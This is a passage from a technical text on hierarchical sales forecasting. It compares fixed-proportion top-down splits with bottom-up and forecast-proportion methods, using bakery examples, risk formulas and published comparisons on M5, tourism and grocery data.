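| Bottom-up | 8.06 | 2.53 | 1.53 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| Top-down, averaged proportion | 2.71 | 3.94 | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.92 |
| Top-down, overall proportion | 2.71 | 3.89 | 2.37 | 2.04 | 1.92 |

The two rules' errors never differ by more than about 1%. Using a fixed split at all has a much larger effect, more than doubling the error for the states and raising it by 70% for the leaves, although bottom-up does far worse on the country total. Fixed proportions give all 304 leaves the country's monthly pattern, even where people travel at different times of year.

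### The study behind the standard rules

Forecasters usually trace the two rules to Gross and Sohl's *Disaggregation Methods to Expedite Product Line Forecasting* (1990). Gross and Sohl wanted to reduce the work of forecasting every item in a product line, so they compared forecasts of individual items with forecasts obtained by splitting the line's total. Each line contained several independent but closely related products.

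Mircetic and colleagues tried 21 ways of setting the proportions, including simple averages of past proportions, lagged proportions and combinations of lagged proportions. A lagged proportion comes from one particular earlier period, such as last month or the same month last year. The combinations apply the idea, from research on combining forecasts, that the average of several imperfect forecasts is often better than any one of them.

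Gross and Sohl recommended the averaged proportion and the overall proportion, which most practitioners still use, according to Mircetic and colleagues. Gross and Sohl also looked for features of a product line that make a split accurate, so that forecasters would know when to use each method. Their own product lines were favourable for splitting because they contained closely related products, which are likely to respond to the same seasons and market swings.

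Mircetic and colleagues tested the rules under much less favourable conditions. They simulated 500 hierarchies, each with eight leaves and 100 months of data, drawing the leaves' trend, seasonality and persistence at random. They then forecast the last 12 months with exponential smoothing. Top-down forecasts with any of the three historical rules did well only for the total and got worse at each level below it. Bottom-up forecasts were more accurate overall.

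The two studies are consistent. Proportions stay roughly constant when the leaves move together, but when each leaf has its own random trend and season, the proportions drift throughout the test period and no average of past proportions can track them.

### Recent windows and fading weights

A forecaster who suspects that proportions are changing can compute them from recent periods only, as the M5 organisers and Ma and Fildes did with the last four weeks. *Forecasting hierarchies* describes the choice between a long and a short window as one between assuming that proportions are stable and assuming that they have changed.

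The right window length depends on how much the child sells. If it sold $n$ units in the window, random variation puts its measured proportion off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in relative terms. A longer window reduces this noise but makes the proportion less current. Suppose the proportions of a slow item (0.25 sales a day) and a fast item (10 a day) have both fallen steadily by a fifth over the past year.

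| Item | Window | Typical error from noise | Error from old data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Four weeks | 38% | 1% | 38% |
| Slow | One year | 10% | 12.5% | 16% |
| Fast | Four weeks | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| Fast | One year | 2% | 12.5% | 13% |

A slow-selling item needs a long window and a fast-selling item a short one, so a single window for a whole shop suits some products badly. If the forecaster uses different windows for different products, the proportions no longer sum to one, and each has to be divided by the total.

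A window also has a sharp edge. An unusual week counts fully until the day it drops out, and then the proportion jumps. Fading weights avoid this by multiplying each period's sales by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for every period that has passed since:

$$p = \frac{\sum_t \lambda^{T-t}\, y_t}{\sum_t \lambda^{T-t}\, Y_t}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the child in the worked example gets 10.3%. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the overall proportion again.

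### Proportions for each weekday or season

A fixed proportion gives every child the same seasonal pattern as the total. Kahn (1998), in *Revisiting Top-Down Versus Bottom-Up Forecasting*, objects that products often don't sell this way. The remedy is to compute a separate proportion for each weekday, month or quarter, using only past periods of the same kind. Ogrodowczyk (2008), in *Disaggregating Forecasts*, reports that this kind of split improved item forecasts at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor.

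However, each proportion is now estimated from less data. A year of the slow item's sales includes about 13 for each weekday, and noise alone gives a proportion based on 13 sales an error of about 28%. This fits Kolassa's finding that separate histories for each weekday barely improved forecasts of single items in M5.

Forecasters can get round this by estimating one seasonal pattern for a group of products and applying it to each member. A bakery might let cakes' share of total sales vary by month but keep each cake's share of cake sales fixed. Babai, Boylan and Rostami-Tabar (2022), in *Demand Forecasting in Supply Chains*, review research on a closely related technique, group seasonal indices. A seasonal index is the ratio of a month's sales to those of an average month.

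The two ways to compute a group index mirror the two standard rules for proportions. Withycombe (1989) computes the index from the group's total sales, so items that sell more count for more. Dalhart (1974) computes an index for each item and averages the results, so all items count equally.

Chen and Boylan (2007) showed that Withycombe's index has a lower squared error than the item's own index if the item's sales, after removing seasonality, vary more relative to their mean than the group's sales do. Withycombe's index is therefore more accurate for noisy items, but it may be less accurate for steady items, even if they have the same seasonal pattern as the rest of the group.

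The grouping can also be wrong, because similar products do not always sell at the same time of year. Boylan and colleagues (2014) therefore used a clustering algorithm to form the groups. Tests on data from a lighting company supported this approach for firms that have no grouping of their own.

### Splitting level by level

In a deep tree, a forecaster can split the root directly among the leaves. Another option is to split it among its children, then split each child's forecast among its own children, and so on down. With the overall proportion and a single window, the result is the same. For jam in one shop of a bakery chain, the shop's total cancels:

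$$\frac{\sum \text{jam in shop}}{\sum \text{shop}} \times \frac{\sum \text{shop}}{\sum \text{chain}} = \frac{\sum \text{jam in shop}}{\sum \text{chain}}$$

So going level by level helps only if the proportions are calculated differently at different levels. The chain could split its total among shops by last month's sales, which are plentiful enough to give precise proportions, and split each shop's total among products by last year's sales.

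Splitting the root forecast directly among the leaves works even when groupings cross, as they do in M5, and the M5 organisers produced their top-down benchmarks this way. Splitting level by level requires a single tree, because crossed groupings give each leaf several parents. Mircetic and colleagues regard top-down in general as suitable only for a single tree, so they left it out of their test on a brewery's sales, which were grouped by region, wholesaler and product type at once.

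Ghelasi and Ziel (2023), in *Hierarchical forecasting for aggregated curves*, tested whether forecasting a series as a proportion of a nearby parent is more accurate than forecasting it as a proportion of a distant root. They used data from the daily auction that sets electricity prices in Germany, where sellers offer volumes at different prices. The supply curve gives the total volume offered up to each price, so every point on the curve is a parent with two children, the point just below it and the volume offered in its own price band.

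If the curve's points are 1, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 15, the second price band contains 3 units. The top-down method forecasts that band as 3/15, or 20%, of the forecast for the whole curve. Ghelasi and Ziel's rule, which they call aggregated-down, forecasts it as 3/4 of the forecast for the second point. This rule needs a separate forecast for every point on the curve, so it lacks top-down's advantage of forecasting only one series.

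Ghelasi and Ziel forecast each day from January to June 2019 using the previous two years of data. With historical proportions, splitting from the nearer parent made the forecasts worse. The average absolute error of the supply curve was 1,897 megawatts for bottom-up, about 2,470 for top-down and about 2,700 for aggregated-down. Averaged and overall proportions gave similar results. Aggregated-down beat bottom-up only when they computed the proportions from forecasts instead of history.

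### Three cases that defeat a fixed proportion

Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010) prove in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* that top-down forecasts are biased for any fixed proportions, even if the forecast of the total is unbiased. The proof requires the method to be unbiased for every possible mix of expected sales. A 60/30/10 split is unbiased if the bakery's expected sales are in that proportion, and biased otherwise. A fixed split that matches the mix therefore works as long as the mix does not change.

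The table shows three situations in which the mix changes. In each, the forecast of the total is exactly right, so all of the error comes from the split.

| Case | Product | Actual sales | Forecast with a fixed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched last month (monthly total 3,000) | Muffins | 300 | 25 |
| | All older products | 2,700 | 2,975 |
| Promotion on cakes (Saturday total 120) | Bread | 50 | 72 |
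| | Cakes | 60 | 36 |
| | Jam | 10 | 12 |
| Opposite seasons (July total 100) | Ice cream | 80 | 50 |
| | Soup | 20 | 50 |

WAPE is 0.18 for the launch, 0.40 for the promotion and 0.60 for the opposite seasons.

The muffins went on sale a month ago and immediately made up 10% of sales. The proportions come from the past 12 months, and the bakery sold muffins in only one of them. Both rules give 0.83%, so the bakery plans for 25 muffins and sells out within the first few days of the month. The rest of the muffins' share is assigned to the older products, whose forecasts are all about 10% too high.

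A one-month window would solve this only if the muffins were on sale for the whole month. If they launched halfway through, last month's proportion is 5%. It is better to measure the muffins' proportion only from launch day and scale the older products to fit the remaining 90%. A 60/30/10 split among bread, cakes and jam then becomes 54/27/9, with 10% for muffins.

A product that goes on sale next month has a historical proportion of zero, so no rule based on the past can help with it. *A Multi-Phase Approach for Product Hierarchy Forecasting in Supply Chain Management* (2020) similarly notes that the standard rules may be of no use after a change in company policy, and that someone then has to estimate the proportions by judgement.

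The promotion doubles the bakery's usual Saturday sales of 30 cakes and takes 10 sales from bread, so total sales rise from 100 to 120. The fixed split spreads the increase of 20 over all three products. It raises the cake forecast by only 6, although cake sales rise by 30, and it raises the bread forecast, although bread sales fall.

The promotion also distorts later forecasts. If the bakery computes its proportions from the last four Saturdays and one of them had the promotion, the overall proportion for cakes is 150/420, or 36%. On the next ordinary Saturday it bakes 36 cakes and sells 30. Leaving promotion days out of the history prevents this but does not improve the forecast for the promotion day itself.

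Forecasting the total is also harder during promotions because, as *Forecasting hierarchies* points out, "all products" has no price of its own. An average price weighted by sales would require forecasts of each product's sales, which the split is supposed to provide.

In the third case, ice cream sells 80 units a month in summer and 20 in winter, and soup does the reverse. Each makes up half of annual sales, so the fixed split forecasts 50 units of each every month and is always off by 30 for each product. Total sales are 100 every month, so the shift between products can't be seen in the total.

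A short window makes this worse when the season changes. Proportions from the last three summer months are 80/20, so the forecast for the first winter month is 80 ice creams and 20 soups, but actual sales are 20 and 80. WAPE is 1.2, which is worse than forecasting zero for both products. Using separate proportions for summer and winter removes the error in this example.

### Why forecasters keep using it

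A fixed split needs a forecasting model for only one series, plus a division for each leaf. Keeping the proportions up to date takes only a running sum of sales for each series. The M5 benchmarks showed that a fixed split can match separate models on single items.

A fixed split is also unlikely to go badly wrong on one product. As long as past sales and the forecast total are not negative, each child's forecast stays between zero and the total. A separate model for a leaf has no such limit and can extend a brief rise in sales into a steep trend. Hyndman and colleagues' review of earlier studies includes a 1988 comparison by Schwarzkopf, Tersine and Morris, which favoured bottom-up forecasting except when data at the lowest level were missing or unreliable.

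People who use forecasts based on historical proportions can check them by hand. If the total forecast is 100 items and jam made up a tenth of recent sales, the forecast for jam is 10 jars. A manager who knows that the supplier has run out can change that one number. Forecasts from a model trained on thousands of series are much harder to explain or correct.

Some proportions are stable. *Forecasting hierarchies* gives the example of shoe sizes, whose distribution changes little over time. A shop can forecast a shoe's total sales and split them by size, even though each size may sell only a few times a year. It can also calculate the proportions from all its shoes together, which gives precise figures and works for a new model with no sales history.

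Gross and Sohl's original aim was to save effort, which matters less now that one pooled model can forecast every leaf. But historical proportions need only past sales, while a pooled model works best with prices, promotions and a long sales history for each item.

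## When a fixed split beats separate forecasts

Splitting a total by fixed proportions saves work and can also improve accuracy. Das and colleagues prove that, in a simplified hierarchy with one root and $K$ children, a fixed split forecasts the children better than separate models do. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the children's behavior that real sales often violate.

### The set-up of the theorem

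In each of $n$ past periods, the forecaster knows $d$ covariates, which are inputs such as the temperature or the number of holidays. The list $x_t$ holds their values, and the root depends on them linearly:

$$Y_t = \theta^\top x_t + \eta_t$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the $d$ true coefficients, which the forecaster has to estimate. The noise $\eta_t$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the covariates. The covariates follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the predictable part of the root has variance $V = \theta^\top \Sigma\,\theta$, called the signal variance.

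Child $i$ has the value $a_{i,t}Y_t$ in period $t$, where $a_{i,t}$ is its proportion. The proportions vary at random from period to period, independently of the covariates, the noise and their own past, and each has a constant mean $p_i$ and variance $s_i$. The best linear forecast of child $i$ is therefore $p_i\theta^\top x$, so all children respond to the covariates in the same way and differ only in size.

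The bottom-up forecaster fits a separate least-squares regression to each child and adds up the forecasts. The top-down forecaster fits one regression to the root and multiplies its forecast by each child's proportion, averaged over the $n$ periods.

The covariates in this set-up have zero mean and there is no constant term, so the root is negative as often as it is positive, unlike sales. This simplification makes it possible to write the expected errors as formulas.

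### The two risk formulas

Das and colleagues score each method by its excess risk, which is the expected squared gap between its forecast and the best linear forecast. This leaves out the noise that no method could predict. For the root's regression, the excess risk is

$$R = \frac{d}{n-d-1}\,\sigma^2,$$

which rises with the number of coefficients and the noise and falls as the history grows. Added up over all the children, the excess risks of the two methods are

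$$\text{bottom-up} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i^2\,R + \sum_i s_i\,R$$

$$\text{top-down} \;=\; \sum_i p_i^2\,R + \frac{\sum_i s_i}{n}\,V + \frac{\sum_i s_i}{n}\,R$$

Both methods' errors contain $\sum p_i^2 R$, the error in the root's estimated coefficients passed down to the children. The methods differ in how they handle the random movement of the proportions. In a separate regression for a child, this movement acts as extra noise and adds error to all $d$ of the child's estimated coefficients, which gives the term $\sum s_i R$.

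In the top-down method, the movement affects only one number per child, the averaged proportion. Averaging over $n$ periods cuts its variance to $s_i/n$. Multiplying the error in that average by the signal gives the second term, and multiplying it by the error in the root's coefficients gives the tiny third term.

The bottom-up figure is a lower bound because Das and colleagues drop a term that cannot be negative. A changing proportion also scales the predictable part of the root up and down, and the child's regression sees this as noise too. For normal covariates, the dropped term works out at

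$$\sum_i s_i\,V\cdot\frac{1}{n+2}\left(\frac{nd-2}{n-d-1}+2\right),$$

or roughly $\sum s_i V (d+2)/n$. With this term restored, top-down has the lower risk whenever the assumptions hold, however strong the signal.

### Ten children, five covariates, a hundred days

If $K=10$, $d=5$, $n=100$, and the signal and noise variances are both 1, then $R = 5/94$, or about 0.053. Suppose the proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of positive proportions that sum to one, with one parameter for each child. If all ten parameters equal $\alpha$, each child's proportion has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of $0.09/(10\alpha+1)$, so the proportions stay close to their means when $\alpha$ is large.

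| | Volatile proportions ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Stable proportions ($\alpha = 10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each proportion | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bottom-up risk, lower bound | 0.0293 | 0.0058 |
| Bottom-up risk, with the dropped term | 0.0615 | 0.0064 |
| Top-down risk | 0.0101 | 0.0054 |

All of these risks include the same 0.0053 from the root's coefficients. When proportions are stable, this term makes up nearly all of the risk, so the two methods nearly tie. When proportions are volatile, bottom-up has at least 2.9 times the risk of top-down, and about six times with the dropped term included. The gain from a fixed split therefore comes from proportions that vary widely around a constant mean, though steady proportions might seem the more natural case for it.

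If $N$ customers each pick one of ten products at random, the variance of a product's proportion is $0.09/N$. By this measure, the volatile case corresponds to a parent that sells two units a day, and the stable case to one that sells 101. Within the theorem, large gains therefore occur in small families of slow-selling items.

Das and colleagues also derive a corollary for many children. It assumes that every Dirichlet parameter is $1/K$, the signal variance equals the noise variance, and there are at least twice as many periods as covariates. The bottom-up risk is then at least some constant times $\min(K, d)$ times the top-down risk. The top-down risk is the sum of a term of order $1/n$ for learning the proportions and a term of order $d/(nK)$ for learning the root's coefficients. The bottom-up risk is of order $d/n$, which is $d$ times the first term and $K$ times the second, so the ratio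 of the two risks depends on the smaller of $d$ and $K$.

When $K = 10$, parameters of $1/K$ equal the 0.1 in the volatile column. If the parameters stay at 10 instead, the lower bound exceeds the shared term by only about a tenth, regardless of the number of children.

### The root forecast is the same either way

Das and colleagues motivate top-down forecasting by the smoothness of the root, which makes it easier to predict. In their theorem, however, both methods give exactly the same forecast of the root. If $X$ is the table of past covariates and $b_i$ the history of child $i$, the child's estimated coefficients are $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top b_i$. Adding these over all children gives

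$$(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \sum_i b_i = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

which is the regression for the root. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, prove the general version: least-squares forecasts add up whenever every series uses the same covariates. In the example, both methods have an excess risk of 0.053 at the root, and the whole gain lies in the children.

The gain comes from estimating fewer parameters. Ten separate regressions have 50 coefficients, while the top-down method has five coefficients and nine free proportions. A pooled model that fitted one set of coefficients to all the children and scaled it by each child's size would achieve the same reduction without forecasting the root. The theorem therefore favours a fixed split over separate models but does not cover pooled ones. Separate models also did worst at item level in Ma and Fildes's tests.

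### When the children respond differently

The assumption that matters most is that every child has the root's coefficients times a constant. Suppose child $i$ has the true coefficients $p_i\theta + \delta_i$ instead, where $\delta_i$ is the part that a fixed split cannot reproduce. The top-down risk then gains the term

$$\sum_i \delta_i^\top \Sigma\,\delta_i,$$

which does not contain $n$. More data shrinks every other term towards zero but leaves this one as it is. Separate regressions estimate $\delta_i$ along with everything else, so their risk does not change.

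In the bakery's cake promotion, for example, the fixed split predicts only 6 of the 30 extra cake sales, even if the bakery has hundreds of past promotions to learn from. A fixed split makes the same kind of lasting error for products with opposite seasons.

In the example with ten children, separate regressions become as accurate as the fixed split once the typical relative difference between the children's true coefficients and the split reaches the level given in the table. This assumes the forecaster knows the mean proportions exactly.

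| Days of history | Volatile proportions | Stable proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 3% |

With stable proportions and three years of daily data, a separate regression forecasts a product more accurately than a fixed split if the product's response to weather or holidays differs from the shop's by a few percent. When proportions are volatile, a fixed split can be badly wrong and still forecast more accurately than a separate regression for a long time.

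A mean proportion that drifts over time causes similar problems. Real hierarchies depart from the theorem's assumptions to different degrees. Das and colleagues cite their own benchmarks in support of the theorem, and on M5 a basic top-down method did beat bottom-up, with an average CRPS of 0.119 against 0.163 using the same ARIMA models. But on Favorita, top-down did worse, scoring 0.495 against 0.139 for bottom-up.

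### Why the theorem cannot favour learned proportions

In this set-up, next week's proportions do not depend on the covariates, the total or last week's proportions. The best forecast of child $i$'s proportion is therefore its mean $p_i$, and the average of its past proportions is a sound estimate of that mean. A model that predicted proportions from prices or weekdays would add error by fitting chance patterns.

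Das and colleagues use their theorem to motivate a neural network that predicts proportions, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that the theory covers only historical proportions, and they leave predicted ones to future work. The theorem assumes that the mean proportions don't change, whereas the network can beat the historical average only if they change in some predictable way, so any case for the network has to come from experiments.

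### The objection that top-down forecasts are biased

The best-known theoretical argument against fixed splits is the proof by Hyndman and colleagues that they give biased forecasts. They write every method that makes forecasts coherent in the form

$$\tilde{y} = S\,G\,\hat{y}.$$

The vector $\hat{y}$ holds the base forecasts of all series, the matrix $G$ turns them into leaf forecasts, and the summing matrix $S$ adds these up. For bottom-up, $G$ picks out the leaf forecasts. For top-down, the first column of $G$ holds the proportions and every other entry is zero, because the method uses only the root forecast.

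Suppose the base forecasts are unbiased, so that each is right on average, and let $\beta$ hold the true means of the leaves. The base forecasts then average $S\beta$, and the method's leaf forecasts average $GS\beta$. They are unbiased if $GS\beta = \beta$. For this to hold for every possible $\beta$, $GS$ must be the identity matrix. With the bakery's 60/30/10 split it is

$$GS = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

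Every row of $GS$ is a multiple of the others, so whatever the proportions, it has rank one and cannot equal the identity matrix for three products, which has rank three. Multiplying by $GS$ adds up the three means and splits the total 60/30/10, which loses all information about the original mix. For example, the promotion Saturday's means of (50, 60, 10) become (72, 36, 12).

A top-down split with proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) leaves leaf means of (60, 30, 10) unchanged. *Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* (2026) gives the general rule that a top-down split leaves coherent values unchanged only if each leaf equals the total times its fixed proportion.

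Nguyen and colleagues show that top-down methods can give unbiased forecasts, contrary to the conclusion of Hyndman and colleagues, which OTexts repeats as a disadvantage of all top-down methods. The condition $GS = I$ is sufficient for unbiasedness, but it is necessary only if the leaf means can take any values.

In one example, two children share a hidden factor $f_t$, which carries over 60% of its value from one period to the next. Each child equals $1 + 0.8f_t$ plus its own noise, and all the noise terms have variance 1. The two children always have the same mean, so splitting an unbiased forecast of the total in half gives unbiased forecasts of both.

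Children that share a factor do not always have fixed mean proportions. If one child had a constant of 2 instead of 1, its mean proportion would be 67% when the factor is 0 and 61% when it is 1, so no fixed split would fit both cases.

The example also shows a second way for a fixed split to win, even with no estimation error. Nguyen and colleagues give each series the best possible forecast from its own history. A child's own forecast then has an error variance of 1.80. By their equations, half of the total's forecast has an error variance of 1.75, and the total's forecast scores 4.99 against 5.04 for the sum of the children's forecasts. The children's separate noise partly cancels in the total, so its history shows the shared factor more clearly. The gain is only about 3% per child, but it would remain with unlimited data.

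In the set-up of Das and colleagues, the children's means also always keep the proportions $p_i$, so the objection does not apply. When the coefficients differ, the split is biased, with squared bias $\sum\delta_i^\top\Sigma\,\delta_i$.

### Trading bias for variance

A biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one, because the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. For an item that sells 0.25 units a day, an average of four weeks' sales is an unbiased forecast, but it is typically off by 38%. Its expected squared error is 3.6 times that of a forecast that is always 20% too low.

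*Comparisons of aggregate variable forecasts using aggregate and disaggregate models* describes the same trade-off between bias and variance for forecasts of a total. Differences between the parts bias a model fitted to the total, while errors in the detailed data raise the variance of separate models. Mean squared error includes both effects. Ben Taieb and Koo (2019), in *Regularized regression for hierarchical forecasting*, apply this trade-off to reconciliation and drop the requirement that the adjusted forecasts be unbiased.

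Squared error understates the harm of a consistent bias, though. A forecast with high variance is too high in some weeks and too low in others, but one that is 20% too low every week leaves the same product short every week, and averaging over a longer period does not reduce the bias.

Hyndman and colleagues tested the methods on quarterly Australian tourism data from 1998 to 2006, with the country split by purpose of travel, then by state, then into capital city and elsewhere. The table shows the average percentage error over forecasts one to eight quarters ahead. The last column is for separate forecasts of all series, adjusted so that they add up.

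| Level | Top-down | Bottom-up | Adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Purpose of travel | 16.2 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| State | 41.1 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Capital city or elsewhere | 50.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |

The fixed split was as accurate as the alternatives at the country level but less accurate at every level below it. Hyndman and colleagues attribute bottom-up's good result to strong trends and seasonality even in the most detailed series, and expect it would do worse with noisier data. Their explanation fits the two risk formulas, since low noise reduces the estimation error of separate models, and seasonal patterns that differ between series make a fixed split wrong.

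### Older comparisons of the two methods

Studies since the 1960s have disagreed on which method is better, often because they used different data. Gross and Sohl, who worked with closely related products, found top-down more accurate in two of three product lines. Dangerfield and Morris (1992) added up pairs of series from the M-competition, a 1982 forecasting contest, to make more than 15,000 artificial totals. They found bottom-up more accurate for the individual series in most cases, especially when the two series in a pair were highly correlated or one was much larger than the other.

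Adding two highly correlated series cancels little of their noise, so the total is hardly easier to forecast than its parts. This helps explain the result for correlated pairs, which looks odd because series that move together should have steadier proportions. A hierarchy with only two children also gives top-down the least to gain from summing. And series paired from a general collection, unlike the products in one line, have no particular reason to keep a constant mix.

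*Top-Down or Bottom-Up* (Gordon, Morris and Dangerfield, 1997) again favoured bottom-up when a statistical model makes the forecasts, but reported that top-down works well when the items in a family are equal in size.

Rostami-Tabar, Babai and colleagues (2015), in *Non-stationary Demand Forecasting by Cross-Sectional Aggregation*, review a 1984 result by Lütkepohl that supports the estimation argument. Summing the forecasts of the parts may give a better forecast of the total when the forecaster knows the process that generates the data, but forecasting the total directly was better when the forecaster had to estimate the model from the data.

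Their own study concerns products whose average sales wander. Demand $y_t$ follows

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - \phi\,\varepsilon_{t-1},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The underlying level moves by $(1-\phi)\varepsilon_t$ each period, so it is almost constant when $\phi$ is near 1 and moves a lot when $\phi$ is small. Simple exponential smoothing with a weight of $1-\phi$ is the best forecast for such a series.

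Rostami-Tabar and colleagues prove that the two methods have equal errors for the total if all items have the same $\phi$. The reason is similar to the one for shared covariates. When every series is smoothed with the same weight, the item forecasts add up to the forecast for the total.

They then simulated pairs of items with different values of $\phi$ and different correlations between the items' noise. For the total, top-down reduced the error variance by up to 15% when the correlation was strongly positive and the two values of $\phi$ had opposite signs. With negative correlation, bottom-up was better, sometimes much better. For the individual items, bottom-up was more accurate in every simulated setting. Top-down came close only when the correlation and both values of $\phi$ were near 1, meaning the items moved together and had nearly constant levels.

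This happens because item levels drift. Suppose a split is exactly right when the forecaster sets it. After 32 weeks, an item with $\phi = 0.5$ has typically drifted from its starting level by 2.8 times the standard deviation of its weekly noise, compared with 0.28 times for an item with $\phi = 0.95$. Exponential smoothing follows this drift, but a fixed proportion does not. A fixed split therefore does worse when autocorrelation is high, meaning that sales tend to stay near their recent values, because an item's recent sales then hold information that the split ignores.

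Rostami-Tabar and colleagues confirmed this on weekly sales from a European grocery chain, where 424 of 1,798 products followed the wandering process. They fitted the models on 70 weeks and tested them on the next 33. For the total of the 424 products, the two methods differed by about 1%. The table shows the results for individual products, where a ratio of 2 means top-down had twice the error variance of bottom-up.

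| $\phi$ | Products | Top-down error variance relative to bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 4 | 2.42 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 8 | 2.09 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 17 | 1.89 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 32 | 1.74 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 67 | 1.65 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 108 | 1.42 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 141 | 1.30 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 47 | 1.16 |

The penalty for a fixed split shrinks steadily as the levels become more constant, but it never disappears. The study's choice of products favours bottom-up forecasting, because it kept only those with wandering levels, for which exponential smoothing is the ideal model. It left out the other 1,374, including any with constant average sales, which come closest to the assumptions of Das and colleagues.

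## Proportions computed from forecasts of the children

Fixed proportions become inaccurate when the mix of products changes, because they are averages of past mixes. *Hierarchical forecasts for Australian domestic tourism* (Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman, 2009) proposed computing the proportions from forecasts instead. The forecaster makes a base forecast for every series in the tree. Each child's forecast proportion is its base forecast divided by the sum of the base forecasts of all its parent's children. The forecaster then splits the parent's forecast by these proportions.

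Suppose a parent has a forecast of 200 and its three children have forecasts of 30, 50 and 100. The children's forecasts add up to 180, so their proportions are 30/180, 50/180 and 100/180. Multiplying each proportion by 200 gives 33.3, 55.6 and 111.1, which add up to 200. This is the same as multiplying every child's forecast by 200/180.

In a deeper tree, the forecaster repeats this at each parent, from the root downwards. For a leaf $j$ that lies $K$ levels below the root, OTexts gives the proportion of the root as

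$$p_j=\prod^{K-1}_{\ell=0}\frac{\hat{y}_{j}^{(\ell)}}{\hat{S}_{j}^{(\ell+1)}}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_j^{(\ell)}$ is the base forecast of the series $\ell$ levels above the leaf, with $\ell = 0$ for the leaf itself. $\hat{S}_j^{(\ell+1)}$ is the sum of the base forecasts of that series and its siblings.

Suppose the child with a forecast of 100 has two children of its own, with forecasts of 45 and 75. The smaller one's proportion of the root is 45/120 × 100/180, or 20.8%, so its forecast becomes 41.7. Splitting the root directly among the four leaves would leave it at 45, because the leaf forecasts of 30, 50, 45 and 75 already add up to the root forecast of 200. The two methods give the same result with the overall historical proportion, but they differ here because the middle series has its own forecast.

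### The three hard cases again

A fixed split gave wrong forecasts for the launch, the promotion and the opposite seasons, even with a perfect forecast of the total. The table applies forecast proportions to the same cases, again with the correct total. The muffins have one month of sales, 300, which serves as their forecast. The older products sold 3,000 a month before the launch and 2,700 after it, and exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1 lowers their forecast only to 2,970. For the promotion, the cake model uses the promotion calendar, but the bread model does not. The seasonal models for ice cream and soup are slightly off.

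| Case | Product | Actual sales | Base forecast | After scaling to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Muffins | 300 | 300 | 275 |
| | All older products | 2,700 | 2,970 | 2,725 |
| Promotion on cakes | Bread | 50 | 60 | 55.4 |
| | Cakes | 60 | 60 | 55.4 |
| | Jam | 10 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Opposite seasons | Ice cream | 80 | 76 | 77.6 |
| | Soup | 20 | 22 | 22.4 |

WAPE falls from 0.18 to 0.02 for the launch, from 0.40 to 0.09 for the promotion and from 0.60 to 0.05 for the seasons.

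All of the improvement comes from the children's models. If the cake model ignored promotions, the base forecasts would be 60, 30 and 10, and scaling them to 120 would give 72, 36 and 12, the same as the fixed split. Flat forecasts for ice cream and soup would also give the same 50/50 split as before. A product that launches next month has no history to model, but if a planner judges that it will sell 300, that number can be its base forecast. Historical proportions don't allow this.

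Scaling also spreads the gap over every child, including those that didn't cause it. The muffin and cake forecasts were exactly right before scaling, and the excess came from the older products and the bread.

### What the split inherits from the children

The main drawback is that every leaf needs a forecast, including the sparse ones that top-down forecasting was meant to avoid having to forecast. For M5, that means 30,490 leaf forecasts as well as the forecast of the total.

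Suppose child $i$'s base forecast is off by a relative error $e_i$, so that 0.2 means 20% too high. If its true proportion is $p_i$, its forecast proportion is

$$\hat{p}_i = p_i\,\frac{1+e_i}{1+\bar{e}}, \qquad \bar{e} = \sum_j p_j e_j.$$

If every child's forecast is off by the same percentage, the error cancels when the proportions are computed. If 400 item forecasts are all 20% too high, the proportions are still exact. This is useful with pooled models, whose item forecasts often missed in the same direction in Ma and Fildes's tests.

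Errors that differ between children do not cancel in the proportions. Across 400 slow items with unrelated errors, $\bar{e}$ is close to zero, so each proportion is about as wrong as the item's own forecast. In a small family, one child's error also spreads to its siblings. If the largest child in the example has a forecast of 140 instead of 100, the other two drop from 33.3 and 55.6 to 27.3 and 45.5.

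The median forecast for a sparse series, such as sales of a slow-selling item, is often zero. If all the children of a parent have forecasts of zero, their proportions are 0/0, which is undefined. A model that extends a falling trend can also produce negative forecasts. Forecasts of 6 and −5 add up to 1, so a parent forecast of 10 would be split into 60 and −50.

Forecast proportions can also be biased when every base forecast is unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased forecasts is generally biased. Suppose two items each sell one unit a week. The forecast is always 1 for the first item, and 0 or 2 with equal chance for the second. The second item's proportion is then 0 or 2/3, which averages 1/3 instead of 1/2, so its forecast is a third too low on average even if the forecast of the total is exact. If each item instead sells 50 units a week, and the forecast is always 50 for the first and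 45 or 55 with equal chance for the second, the second item's forecast is only 0.25% too low on average.

Hyndman and colleagues' proof that fixed proportions produce biased forecasts does not cover forecast proportions, because these change with the base forecasts. The bias here comes from dividing each child's forecast by the sum of the children's forecasts, and it shrinks as those forecasts improve.

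### The Australian tourism comparison

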